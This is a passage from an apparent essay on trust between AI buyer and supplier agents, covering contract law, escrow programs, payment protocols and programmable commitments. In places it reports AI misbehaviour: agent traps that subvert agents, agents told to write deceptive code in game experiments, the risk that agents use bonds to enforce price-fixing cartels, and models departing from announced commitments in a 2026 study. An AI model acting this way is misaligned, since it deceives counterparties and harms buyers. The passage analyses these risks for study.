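Courts sometimes award the full value of the promise. In Katz v. Danny Dare (1980), a company persuaded an ageing employee who earned about $23,000 a year to retire by promising him a pension of $13,000 a year for life. It stopped paying after about three years, and a Missouri court ordered it to pay what it owed. Deliberate deception can increase the award. In another of the Restatement's illustrations, a distributor mistakenly tells a would-be radio dealer that he has won a franchise. The dealer spends $1,150 preparing for business, and the distributor owes him that amount. If the distributor lies to him with the manufacturer's approval, and also makes him buy a former dealer's assets, the manufacturer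 owes him the lost profit on 30 radios as well as his expenses.

### How far other countries go

English courts mostly treat promissory estoppel as a defence. In the High Trees case (1947), a landlord had halved the rent on a block of flats because the tenant company couldn't fill them during the war. The judge, Alfred Denning, said that the landlord could charge the full rent once the flats had filled up but could not have claimed the difference for the war years. In Combe v. Combe (1951), a man promised his former wife £100 a year and never paid. She had not applied to a court for maintenance, and she sued on the promise. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim because the doctrine can protect someone from a demand but can't by itself create a right to be paid.

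Australia's highest court went further in Waltons Stores v. Maher (1988). A retailer was negotiating to lease a building that the Mahers would construct for it. The Mahers thought the deal was practically settled, so they demolished the old building and started work. The retailer knew this and was having doubts, but said nothing for weeks before pulling out. The court held it liable even though it had never signed the lease.

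A buyer agent in London that turns down another supplier because of a bare assurance may therefore have no claim, while one in Sydney does. For international sales of goods between businesses, a 1980 United Nations convention often replaces national law. The convention prevents a seller from withdrawing an offer that the buyer reasonably treated as irrevocable and acted on, which is close to the rule in Drennan. An agent that deals across borders should agree with the other side on which country's law applies before it relies on anything.

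### How often such claims succeed

Legal scholars disagree about how much the American doctrine achieves in practice. Daniel Farber and John Matheson examined more than 200 cases in a 1985 article and concluded that courts were enforcing serious commercial promises even when there was little evidence of reliance, and usually awarded the promises' full value. Robert Hillman, in a 1998 study of two years of decisions from the mid-1990s, found that most claims failed and that reliance still mattered a great deal.

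A buyer agent should probably pay more attention to Hillman, because it needs to know how likely a claim is to succeed, while Farber and Matheson were mainly interested in why courts enforce the promises they do. But the failure rate in published judgments isn't the chance of losing any particular claim, because strong claims often settle before judgment. American lawyers are also expected to raise every possible ground, as Open Casebook notes, so a single lawsuit may rest on five or six. Promissory estoppel will often be the fallback for a plaintiff with no contract.

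Even a reported victory may not bring money for some time. The yogurt business won only the right to take its case to a jury, and the daughter in Maine had her case sent back to the trial court for reconsideration.

### Whose promise it is when software writes it

The buyer also needs someone to sue. An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so its promise is of little use unless the law treats it as a promise by its principal.

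American law settled much of this long ago for simpler programs. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states, covers any "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. The official commentary treats such a program as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act.

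Under section 14, as worded in Minnesota's version (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated Transactions*), two electronic agents can make a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The US Congress passed a similar rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, but it applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

That condition matters more for language models than it did for ordering software in 2000. The 1999 Act's drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition.

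The United Nations commission on trade law has since proposed a more direct answer. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. To identify that person, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. A supplier can't disown its agent's message just because the message was unexpected. The Model Law has legal force only where a country enacts it.

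It also leaves the buyer to prove that the message really came from the supplier's system. UNCITRAL calls verifying this authentication, and distinguishes it from attribution. If a thief's agent poses as a well-known supplier, the supplier has probably promised nothing.

Firms that trade frequently can settle some of these questions in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026). The European Law Institute has not adopted the May 2026 working draft, but in 2025 it adopted model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

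### What a principal knows when its agent makes a deal

Some rules of contract law depend on what a party knew. For example, a buyer who knows that a price is a mistake usually can't hold the seller to it. But if two programs made the deal, perhaps no person knew anything about it at the time.

Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After it changed some passwords in April 2017, its trading program lost access to outside prices, and the exchange ran short of orders. The exchange's software then forced two customers to buy the currency Ethereum at the best price available. The only seller with a suitable offer was B2C2, whose program was set to sell at 10 bitcoin per unit when no other prices were available. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold its Ethereum for about 250 times the market rate of about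 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day.

The court ruled that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. Both programs had worked as designed, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The price could have been challenged if he had chosen it knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and intending to exploit that mistake. But he had chosen it so that the program would keep running when the market was empty.

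This reasoning fits a program that always gives the same answer to the same input. Nobody chooses a language model's individual offers in advance, so judges can learn little about them from its programmer's state of mind. They may instead look at the principal's instructions, or at what the principal learned while the agent was running. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this but decided to leave it to the courts.

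### Whether it is reasonable to believe a chat message

A claim based on reliance also fails if the reliance was unreasonable. The best-known ruling on an automated message favoured the person who believed it, Jake Moffatt. Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of their ticket being issued, even if they had already flown. It also linked to a page that contradicted this.

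In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued in effect that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another.

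A buyer agent shouldn't rely too heavily on this decision. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for carelessly misstating an existing policy, which is a matter of fact, not for breaking a promise. Moffatt was also a grieving consumer, whereas an agent can read a linked page in a second, so a court might well expect it to notice the contradiction. And Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a disclaimer would have protected it.

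Suppose the supplier's chat window carries the notice "AI responses may contain errors and are not binding offers". Under the reasoning in Drennan, a court should respect a clear statement that a price isn't firm. But if the supplier's agent has taken payment and arranged shipment under the same notice for months, the buyer can argue that the supplier itself treats such messages as binding. This argument has support in the commentary to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, under which courts should look for an agreement in all the surrounding circumstances as well as the words. The buyer's safest course is to ask for confirmation outside the chat, for example in a signed order form.

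UNCITRAL starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system for trade bears the risk of what it produces. If a supplier could escape its promises by arguing that language models are known to make mistakes and nobody should believe them, a firm could avoid its obligations by choosing unreliable software. UNCITRAL's optional article 8 makes an exception if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

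Under that test, the content of the promise matters more than whether software wrote it. A supplier would expect its agent to offer to ship a stock item tomorrow at about the usual price, but not to offer the same goods for $1 or, if the agent is a language model, to promise to deliver them in person. For offers between these extremes, the receiving agent should compare the offer with others in the market, as the California court did with paving bids.

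The requirement of reasonable reliance also limits how much the law can add to a buyer's confidence. If the buyer's log shows that it thought the supplier was 30% likely to keep a bare assurance, and relied on it only because it hoped to sue, the supplier has a good argument that the reliance was unreasonable. Under an ordinary contract, such as the prepaid order, the supplier owes the goods however doubtful the buyer was.

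### What a legal claim is worth to the buyer

Suppose the buyer expects to recover an average of $50 of its $100, after costs, whenever the supplier fails to ship. Its expected loss falls from $100 to $50, and its reliance threshold falls from 77% to 50/80, or about 63%. In general, if *R* is the average amount it would recover in dollars, then

threshold = (100 − *R*)/(130 − *R*)

The $50 is the average recovery if the buyer has an even chance of getting the $100 price back. A court might also award the $30 of profit the buyer missed. With an even chance of getting $130, the average recovery would be $65 and the threshold would be about 54%.

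For an order this small, though, half the loss is optimistic. Moffatt's tribunal fees came to C$125. Suppose a buyer has to pay $125 to bring its claim and gets the fee back only if it wins and the supplier pays. A $100 claim is then worth making only if the chance of both is at least 125/225, or 56%. The table shows how this changes with order size, if the buyer needs no lawyer, claims only the price, and values the goods at 30% more than they cost.

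| Price paid | Chance of winning and being paid | Average recovery after fee | Reliance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $0 (not worth suing) | 77% |
| $100 | 80% | $55 | 60% |
| $1,000 | 50% | $438 | 65% |
| $1,000 | 80% | $775 | 43% |
| $10,000 | 50% | $4,938 | 63% |
| $10,000 | 80% | $7,975 | 40% |

These figures don't include the buyer's time. Moffatt waited 15 months from the first refund request to the decision. Agents may make claims much easier to prepare, since most of the work is paperwork, but they can't make a supplier pay.

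The buyer may also have very little chance of being paid. A buyer that knows only the agent's name has nobody to sue, and finding the firm behind the agent may cost more than the order was worth. If the supplier is abroad, the buyer may have to win in its own courts and then ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, or sue again there with a foreign lawyer. A supplier that has spent the money or closed down can't pay even if the buyer wins.

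Suppliers that break their promises are also likely to be harder to sue than suppliers in general, because cheats have reason to hide. Suppose a buyer can identify and sue 70 out of 100 suppliers, and 65 of those 70 would ship, but only 12 of the other 30 would. The buyer could then sue only 5 of the 23 suppliers that wouldn't ship, or 22%. Even if it recovered every dollar from those five, its threshold for a supplier picked at random would fall only to 72%. It would do far better to check who the supplier is before paying. The suppliers it can identify ship 93% of the time, which is enough to justify prepaying even if it could recover nothing in court.

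The threat of a lawsuit may help explain why identifiable suppliers behave better. A supplier that loses must pay $225, including the fee, so a 36% chance of having to pay would outweigh the $80 it gains by not shipping. But the buyer loses money by suing unless its chance of winning is above 56%, and a supplier that knows this has little to fear from a one-off customer. A firm that buys every week might sue at a loss anyway to make other suppliers take its threats seriously, just as the established firm in Kreps and Wilson's model fights its early competitors. For a single $100 order from a stranger, it is usually more practical to have someone else hold the money until the goods arrive, which the next section examines.

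### How to keep a claim alive

A buyer agent can easily improve its legal position while it is still negotiating. It should first ask for a contract, because once an order is accepted, it can avoid most of the argument about whether it reasonably relied on a promise. If the seller will give only an assurance, the agent should try to make it as definite as possible. For example, "We will supply 40 units at $100 each, and this offer stands until 5 p.m. on Friday" leaves much less to argue about than "We should be able to help next week," which commits the seller to almost nothing.

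The agent should also find out who is making the promise. It needs the principal's address and legal name, not just a brand name, and it should confirm both outside the chat, such as through a company register or the supplier's own website.

Section 90 protects only reliance that the promisor should have expected, so the agent should tell the other side what it is about to do. The president of the yogurt business did this when she told the hotel about her October deadline. A buyer agent could write, "We will turn down another offer at noon because of this price. Please tell us before then if the price is not firm." This also gives an honest supplier a chance to correct a mistake. The message must be true, partly because it may later be used as evidence.

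The agent should keep a complete, timestamped record of the exchange and get the supplier to acknowledge the important terms, because a log that only one side holds is easy to dispute. If the supplier backs out, the agent should object at once, look for a reasonable replacement and record what it cost. Drennan did all of this, and the price of the replacement determined his award.

### Why no court should enforce a price-fixing promise

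Competing sellers sometimes promise one another not to charge less than a certain price. Such a promise, like the agreement between rival buyers mentioned earlier, is generally illegal, and a court won't enforce it even if one of the sellers reasonably relied on it. The rule doesn't apply to a supplier's promise to hold a price for a customer until Friday.

Suppose two suppliers each sell ten units a week at $100. Each unit costs them $80, so each supplier makes $200 a week. Their agents agree to charge $125, which raises each supplier's profit to $450. The extra profit all comes from buyers, who together pay $500 more a week. Either supplier could cut its price to $120, take all 20 orders and make $800, so each has good reason to break its promise. A later section describes a simulated market in which language models did break such agreements.

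The supplier that cut its price would keep only $350 if a court made it pay the other's lost $450, so it would do better to stick to the agreement. Enforcement would therefore keep prices high. It would protect the suppliers' reliance on each other's promises but harm buyers, who took no part in the agreement and would be better off if it collapsed. Unenforceable promises are a problem for honest traders, but here buyers benefit from the lack of enforcement and from the suppliers' distrust of each other.

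An agent shouldn't promise a competitor that it will hold a price, even if it intends to break the promise. In the United States, price-fixing is a crime, and the agreement itself is the offence, so a firm can't defend itself by showing that it later charged less. A prosecutor could use the log of the promise as evidence, just as an honest buyer could use a log to prove its claim. If a competitor's agent writes "we will stay at $125 if you do", the agent should refuse plainly and tell its principal.

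An agent that has already agreed to fix prices ought to break its word. It doesn't need the other supplier's consent, since the two had no right to make the bargain at their customers' expense. But quietly undercutting the other supplier may not free the principal from the agreement. American courts generally expect a firm that leaves a price-fixing arrangement to take some clear step, such as telling the other members or going to the authorities. The agent should leave that step to its principal and the principal's lawyers, and stop discussing prices with the other supplier.

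## The view that payment and performance should be locked together in advance

Many engineers would rather change the deal than estimate how likely the supplier is to keep its word. If a third party holds the buyer's $100 until the goods arrive, a supplier that doesn't ship them isn't paid, and the buyer can order from a stranger whose promise it would otherwise have to ignore. The buyer must still trust whoever holds the money and whoever decides whether the goods have arrived, so the change helps only if those parties are easier to judge than the supplier.

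### An escrowed order, step by step

The buyer and the supplier first agree on the goods, the price, the deadline, who will check the delivery and what counts as proof of it. The buyer then pays $100 to the escrow holder. The supplier confirms that the money is there, then spends $80 on the order, ships the goods and sends evidence such as a tracking number. The checker compares the evidence with the agreed terms and tells the holder either to pay the supplier or to refund the buyer. If the deadline passes and the supplier has sent nothing, the holder refunds the buyer without waiting for anyone's approval. If the two sides disagree about what arrived, the holder keeps the money until somebody settles the dispute.

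Suppose the holder charges the buyer $2 whatever happens. The buyer makes $28 if the goods arrive and loses $2 if they don't, so its reliance threshold falls from 77% to 2/30, or about 7%. With a supplier that is 60% likely to ship, the buyer gains $16 on average, whereas it would lose $22 on average by prepaying directly.

With escrow, the supplier also has a reason to ship, because it now makes $20 if it ships and nothing otherwise. This makes its promise what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing.

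A buyer that trusts the supplier enough can save the escrow fee by paying directly. The table shows how much trust is enough when the fee is $2 and the goods are worth 30% more than their price. It treats the supplier as equally likely to ship with or without escrow, which understates its benefit.

| Price | Escrow is worthwhile if the chance of delivery is above | Paying directly is better if the chance is above |
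|---|---|---|
| $5 | Never | 77% |
| $10 | 67% | 80% |
| $100 | 7% | 98% |
| $1,000 | 0.7% | 99.8% |

Locking up the money also costs something, though usually not much. At 10% interest a year, a week's wait for $100 costs about 19 cents. The delay matters more to a supplier that asked for prepayment in order to buy stock. With escrow, this supplier knows the buyer can pay, but it can't spend the money yet. It has to borrow the $80 or ask the escrow holder to release part of the payment early, and the buyer is then relying on a promise again for that part.

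### An escrow program for agents

Two agents can use a program on a blockchain as the escrow holder. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which was still a draft in late November 2026, proposes a standard version for Ethereum. The agent that wants a job done, the client, names a provider and an evaluator, sets an expiry time and locks its payment in the program. The provider does the work and submits a short reference to it, such as a code computed from the finished file. Only the evaluator can then approve the work, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does neither before the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund.

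The expiry rule keeps a client's money from being locked up indefinitely, but it puts the provider at risk. A provider that delivers on time receives nothing if the evaluator is too slow, even if the client bribed the evaluator to delay. The standard even lets the client name itself as evaluator, so the client can take the work and wait for its refund. The supplier in the running example would spend $80 to be paid $100, so it should accept such a job only if it is at least 80% sure that the client will approve the payment.

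The draft warns that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes and that nobody can appeal. One of its examples also shows that a program can lock up the agent's fee without protecting the client's money. A client hires an agent to convert one digital currency into another. The program holds the fee until the job is done, but it passes the client's capital straight to the agent. The example includes no step that returns the capital to the client, so if the capital is $1,000 and the fee is $5, an agent that keeps the capital and submits nothing loses only the $5.

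An agent also needs to check the program. In the sample code that accompanies the draft, an administrator can replace the program and can raise fees to as much as 100%, even on work that a provider has already submitted. The draft's text requires a safeguard that cancels the client's payment if someone has changed the price just before the payment goes through, but the sample code lacks it. Real services may use stricter code, but an agent has to inspect each service's code to find out.

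The buyer should get the escrow program's address from its own platform or another source that the supplier doesn't control. Otherwise, a dishonest supplier can send a link to an escrow service that it runs itself, and a buyer that believes its threshold is 7% will pay into it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues call websites and inputs designed to subvert an agent "agent traps". After getting the address, the buyer should read the blockchain through its own connection to confirm the code, the payee, the amount, the evaluator and the expiry time. The supplier should do the same before it ships.

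Agents use escrow, but apparently for small sums. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a running count on a small data site, lists 413,569 jobs between agents on the Base blockchain and about $1.0 million settled between agents in total. If both figures cover the same jobs, the average is roughly $2.40. The site also counts 17,831 escrows between agents on another blockchain, Cardano, since June 2025. MARC's *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce* describes a service that takes 1% of each completed job, which would be $1 in the running example. In the developers' discussion of *ERC-8183*, a team still on a test network had replaced its percentage fee with a fixed one for small jobs, presumably because 1% of $2.40 is too little to pay someone to judge the work.

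### Who decides whether the goods arrived

An escrow program can't check what is inside a parcel, and a tracking number shows only that something reached the buyer's address. *TessPay* (2026) proposes an escrow program that pays only after checking cryptographic records of what an agent did. The records cover the instruction the agent received, the language model's reply and the agent's exchange with an outside service. They could prove that the supplier's agent booked a courier, but not that the parcel contained the right goods.

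The judge can make two mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that it refuses to pay a supplier that shipped, and *f* the chance that it pays one that didn't. A supplier that ships makes 100(1 − *e*) − 80 dollars on average, and one that doesn't ship makes 100*f*. Shipping is the better choice only if

100(1 − *e*) − 80 > 100*f*, which means *e* + *f* < 0.2

Escrow therefore keeps this supplier honest only if the two error rates add up to less than 20%, the supplier's profit as a share of the price. A lower price reduces this limit, so a buyer that bargains hard needs a more accurate judge. At $85, for example, the limit would be about 6%.

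The buyer's threshold also rises when the judge can make mistakes. If one undelivered order in ten gets paid anyway, the buyer loses an average of $12 on each undelivered order, including the fee. Its threshold is then 12/40, or 30%, which is still far below 77%.

Language models can act as judges, but whether escrow works can depend on how many of them must approve. In a test, a developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion had Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek examine the same work. Two approved it, one found too little evidence, and the system rejected the work because two approvals were not enough. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If all three must approve, they refuse 27% of honest suppliers and almost never pay a cheat. The two error rates add up to more than 20%, so the supplier in the example no longer gains by shipping. If two approvals are enough, each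 error rate falls to about 3%, and escrow works. Real models would do worse, because a misleading photograph is likely to fool all three.

Judges can also take bribes. A supplier that sent nothing could offer the judge almost $100 to say that it had shipped, and a buyer that has the goods could offer as much for a false refund. Either bribe would be far more than an honest fee of $2. Designers in the *ERC-8183* discussion suggest that judges deposit money that they lose if they judge badly, and that a program choose the judge at random so that the client can't pick a friend. They say the judge must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption. For a judge with fifty $100 orders open at once, that could mean a deposit of about $5,000. Another person or program also has to decide whether the judge ruled badly, and could be wrong or corrupt too.

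Judging only the disputed deals would be cheaper. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the supplier deposit a bond in escrow before it starts. The program treats the work as done unless the buyer objects within a set period and deposits a matching bond. If the program can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. Suppose the buyer forfeits a $100 bond if it loses and recovers its $100 payment if it wins. Objecting is then worthwhile only if the buyer has a better than even chance of winning. This discourages a buyer from complaining about goods that did arrive, but it will also deter an honest buyer that can't prove its box was empty. A buyer agent should therefore record the delivery carefully and check it before the period ends.

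### Trading digital goods without a judge

A buyer can receive a file at almost the same moment the supplier receives the money. The usual method depends on a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short code and is impractical to reverse. The supplier encrypts the file with a secret key, then sends the buyer the encrypted file and the hash of the key. The buyer locks $100 in a program that pays the supplier if the supplier publishes a key matching that hash before a deadline, and refunds the buyer otherwise. Once the key is published, the buyer can use it to open the file.

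This hash lock guarantees that the buyer gets a key, but the file it decrypts might contain nonsense. If the buyer already knows the hash of the file it wants, such as a published piece of software, the supplier can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the encrypted file is the right one without revealing its contents. No such proof exists for "a useful report on the market", so the buyer of a report still needs a judge.

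Two agents can also use a hash lock to swap currencies. The first agent chooses a secret and locks its dollars under the secret's hash for 48 hours. The second locks its euros under the same hash for 24 hours. To take the euros, the first agent must reveal the secret, which the second agent then uses to take the dollars. The deadlines must differ because if both locks expired together, the first agent could take the euros in the last minute and reclaim its dollars before the second agent had time to react. Even with the right deadlines, the first agent can wait most of a day to see how exchange rates move and then abandon the swap if it no longer likes the price. The second agent should charge for that option or insist on short deadlines.

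When neither a hash lock nor a judge will work, the buyer can pay in instalments. Suppose the goods divide into ten equal lots, each worth $13 to the buyer, who pays $10 before each lot and stops if one doesn't arrive. A supplier that never meant to ship takes $10, and one that always ships earns the buyer $30. If all suppliers are one or the other, the buyer breaks even on average when the chance of an honest one is 10/40, or 25%. A supplier could also ship nine lots and keep the tenth payment, but the buyer would still finish $17 ahead. Instalments work better for data and computing power, which divide easily, than for a single machine.

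### What a signed payment proves

The best-known payment standards for agents don't hold the money until delivery. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is mainly meant to show that a person authorised an agent's purchase. More than 60 firms supported its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs a description of the purchase. The user then signs two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items, and the payment mandate shows the payment firms that it may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the merchant's description, so nobody can substitute a different purchase afterwards. If the user won't be present, they sign limits in advance. The agent then signs the final mandates, and the merchant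 and payment firms check them against those limits.

The buyer also benefits, because the merchant's signature makes it hard for the merchant to deny later what it offered and at what price. This deals with the problem of each firm holding only its own log. But a merchant can sign the checkout, issue every receipt correctly and never ship. The mandates and receipts then serve as evidence in a dispute that AP2 leaves others to resolve. A buyer using AP2 for the $100 order should therefore keep its 77% threshold unless the card company or another firm is likely to refund it.

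The x402 protocol is closer still to simple prepayment. As Polygon explains, an agent asks a server for something, such as data, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment and asks again. The server verifies the payment, collects it on a blockchain and then sends the data. A separate firm, called a facilitator, may check the payment and pass it on, but Cloudflare notes that it "does not hold funds". A successful payment proves that the server has its money, but the protocol has no refund step at this point if the server then sends rubbish.

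Paying without escrow is reasonable for the sums involved. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports, citing research by the analytics firm Chainalysis, that x402 had handled more than 138 million payments on the Base blockchain by the third quarter of 2026, more than 87% of them for less than 10 cents. An agent that loses 10 cents to a bad server can stop using it, whereas a $2 escrow fee would cost twenty times as much as the order.

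These counts don't show that agents trust one another with large sums. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, finds about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments across three blockchains, an average of 26 cents, and says that most of the volume doesn't come from agents. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million for 109.6 million payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, argue that the number of payments can't measure adoption, because anyone who benefits from a high number can manufacture it.

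### Promises that the other side can read

An agent can also make its promise checkable by handing over the program that will carry it out. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in 2004. In Farrell and Rabin's joint project, Susan and Roberto earned 7 points each if both worked hard and 6 each if both slacked, while a lone slacker got 8 and the partner 5. Suppose that each of them must now submit a program that reads the other's program and then chooses. Susan submits this one:

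*If the other program is identical to this one, work hard. Otherwise, slack.*

If Roberto submits the same text, both programs choose hard work and each player gets 7. If he submits anything else, Susan's program slacks, and the most he can get is 6. He does best by copying her, and she does best by leaving her program as it is. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The two cooperate even though they play only once, with no court and no reputation at stake. But it is also an equilibrium for both programs to always slack, and one extra space in Roberto's copy would make Susan's program slack. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will, however it is worded.

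A language model is much harder to read than a two-line rule, but it can write a short program to act for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models understand such programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless characters. Newer models would probably do better.

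Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the Kimi K2 model write programs for repeated games, reading the opponent's previous program before each new attempt. They told some agents to use deception where it helped. These agents wrote misleading code but didn't do much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents lost a moderate amount to them. When the researchers simulated which types would spread, either cooperators or deceivers could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while agents that simply maximised their own score took over in a more complicated game about collecting coins.

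A supplier can show the buyer one program and run another. Secure hardware guards against this through remote attestation. A protected part of the processor computes a hash of the software it is running and signs it with a key built into the chip. The buyer checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the hash with that of the program it has read. The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, which sometimes fail. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the keys that some Intel chips used to sign attestations.

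Attestation could also show which language model a supplier's agent uses, but that wouldn't reveal whether the supplier has any stock. Attestation is more useful for checking the program that controls the money. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that does this. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro fee, and the agent can act only through it.

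Before each action, the agent must prove mathematically that the action will respect the contract, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. In the example, the agent wants to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. It can't prove that the hotel qualifies, because the hotel has no rating yet. It asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5. Later it books better hotels, obtains the visa, proves that it has done both and collects its fee without the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

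Whether a hotel is good enough is a vague question, so the contract specifies in advance a language model and a prompt that will rate hotels from photographs and reviews. Both sides agree to accept the rating as the truth. This prevents arguments later, but a hotel with fake reviews may still get the required 7.

As Ciliberto and colleagues point out, enforcement can't repair a contract with the wrong terms. The formulas in their simplified example don't specify where the hotels have to be, so an agent could satisfy them with three nights in the wrong town. The agency also earns its fee when the hotels confirm the bookings, before the family stays there. A confirmed booking is itself a promise, and if a hotel cancels a week later, the money has already left escrow.

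### How language models use binding contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared binding contracts with several other ways of getting agents to cooperate. Six language models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games against one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators got 2 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 3 while its partner got 0.

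In the contract version, each model proposed payments that would depend on what the players did. The models then voted on the proposals and decided whether to accept the winning one. A contract could, for example, make anyone who defects pay the other player 2 points. Cooperating would then earn 2 points whatever the other player did, and defecting would earn 1, so even a selfish player should cooperate.

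The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved on average across the four games.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with a record of past play | 23% to 32% |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for those who hand it their decision | 70% |
| Binding contracts | 80% |

This is good evidence that capable agents can write and use binding contracts, and that contracts work much better than records of past play. But the experiment enforced every contract perfectly and for free, so a real escrow service with fees and fallible judges would probably achieve less.

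The models were also worst at writing contracts for the trust game, the game most like prepaying a supplier, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in writing a contract that made cooperation rational 83% of the time, while the other models succeeded 50% to 67% of the time. The average success rate in a public goods game was 94%.

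Contracts didn't benefit all models equally either. On the same scale, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates, one version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114%. Claude averaged 56%, though its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Because a program enforces bad terms as reliably as good ones, an agent needs to read the terms at least as carefully as it checks that they will be enforced.

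### Threats and cartels

The same tools can make a threat credible. Suppose the supplier locks $60 in a program that takes the money if the supplier sells to this buyer for less than $129. The supplier can then truthfully say that it won't go lower, because even at $128.99 it would forfeit more than its profit. The buyer can accept a gain of $1 or go without. If the buyer has bound itself in the same way to pay no more than $81, the two can't trade, and the $50 they could have shared is lost. A thief who has encrypted a firm's files can also use a hash lock to assure the firm that it will get the key if it pays the ransom.

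The buyer loses only $1 by refusing, which weakens the supplier's threat. If suppliers know that an agent always refuses such offers, they have no reason to make it one. A buyer that can get the goods elsewhere for $120 on delivery will do so, and the supplier will lose the sale. The threat is most dangerous to a buyer with a single supplier and no time to look for another.

Cartels are a more serious problem because the people they harm aren't party to the deal. In the earlier price-fixing example, each supplier could make an extra $350 a week by breaking the agreement to charge $125, and no court would stop it. Suppose each supplier locks a $500 bond in a program that reads their published prices. If one supplier charges less than $125, the program pays that supplier's bond to its rival. Undercutting for a week would then lose money, so the cartel would hold without a court. Tewolde and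 colleagues warn that the mechanisms they tested could help agents collude in this way.

Such a program would still miss secret discounts, which have undermined many cartels. It would also leave evidence on a public blockchain, since a bond that depends on a competitor's price is hard to explain innocently. But an investigator would have to find the bond and connect it to the firms behind it.

The oversight that Tomašev and colleagues propose in *Virtual Agent Economies* would help with this. It has three levels and includes a record of all the agents' actions that nobody can alter. AI systems would watch the market as it runs and flag signs of fraud or manipulation. Automated adjudicators could then freeze an account or a transaction while they gather evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. The paper recommends testing this in supervised pilots, for example on a university's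 energy grid, before relying on it widely.

The proposal's privacy protections could also help cartels hide. To protect users, it recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a buyer show that it has enough money without revealing its whole budget. Agents could also use them to stop observers from linking their transactions over time. That would protect an honest buyer from a supplier that wants to know how much it can charge, but it would also make it harder to notice that two suppliers' bonds depend on the same price. Overseers would need some way to access the hidden information, and traders would then have to trust them not to misuse it.

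## Do AI agents keep the promises they make?

Farrell and Rabin assume a ruthless speaker, who would keep the buyer's prepayment and not ship the goods. An agent that follows a rule of keeping its word would ship them, as many people would. In 2026, several teams tested whether AI agents behave more like the ruthless speaker or the agent that keeps its word.

### Announcements that the models did not choose

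The broadest test is the April 2026 experiment by Shi and colleagues, which covered nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and six one-round games for groups of three to five. The experimenters assigned the announcements. Each model read the rules, the announcement it had supposedly made and the other players' announcements, and then chose its move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

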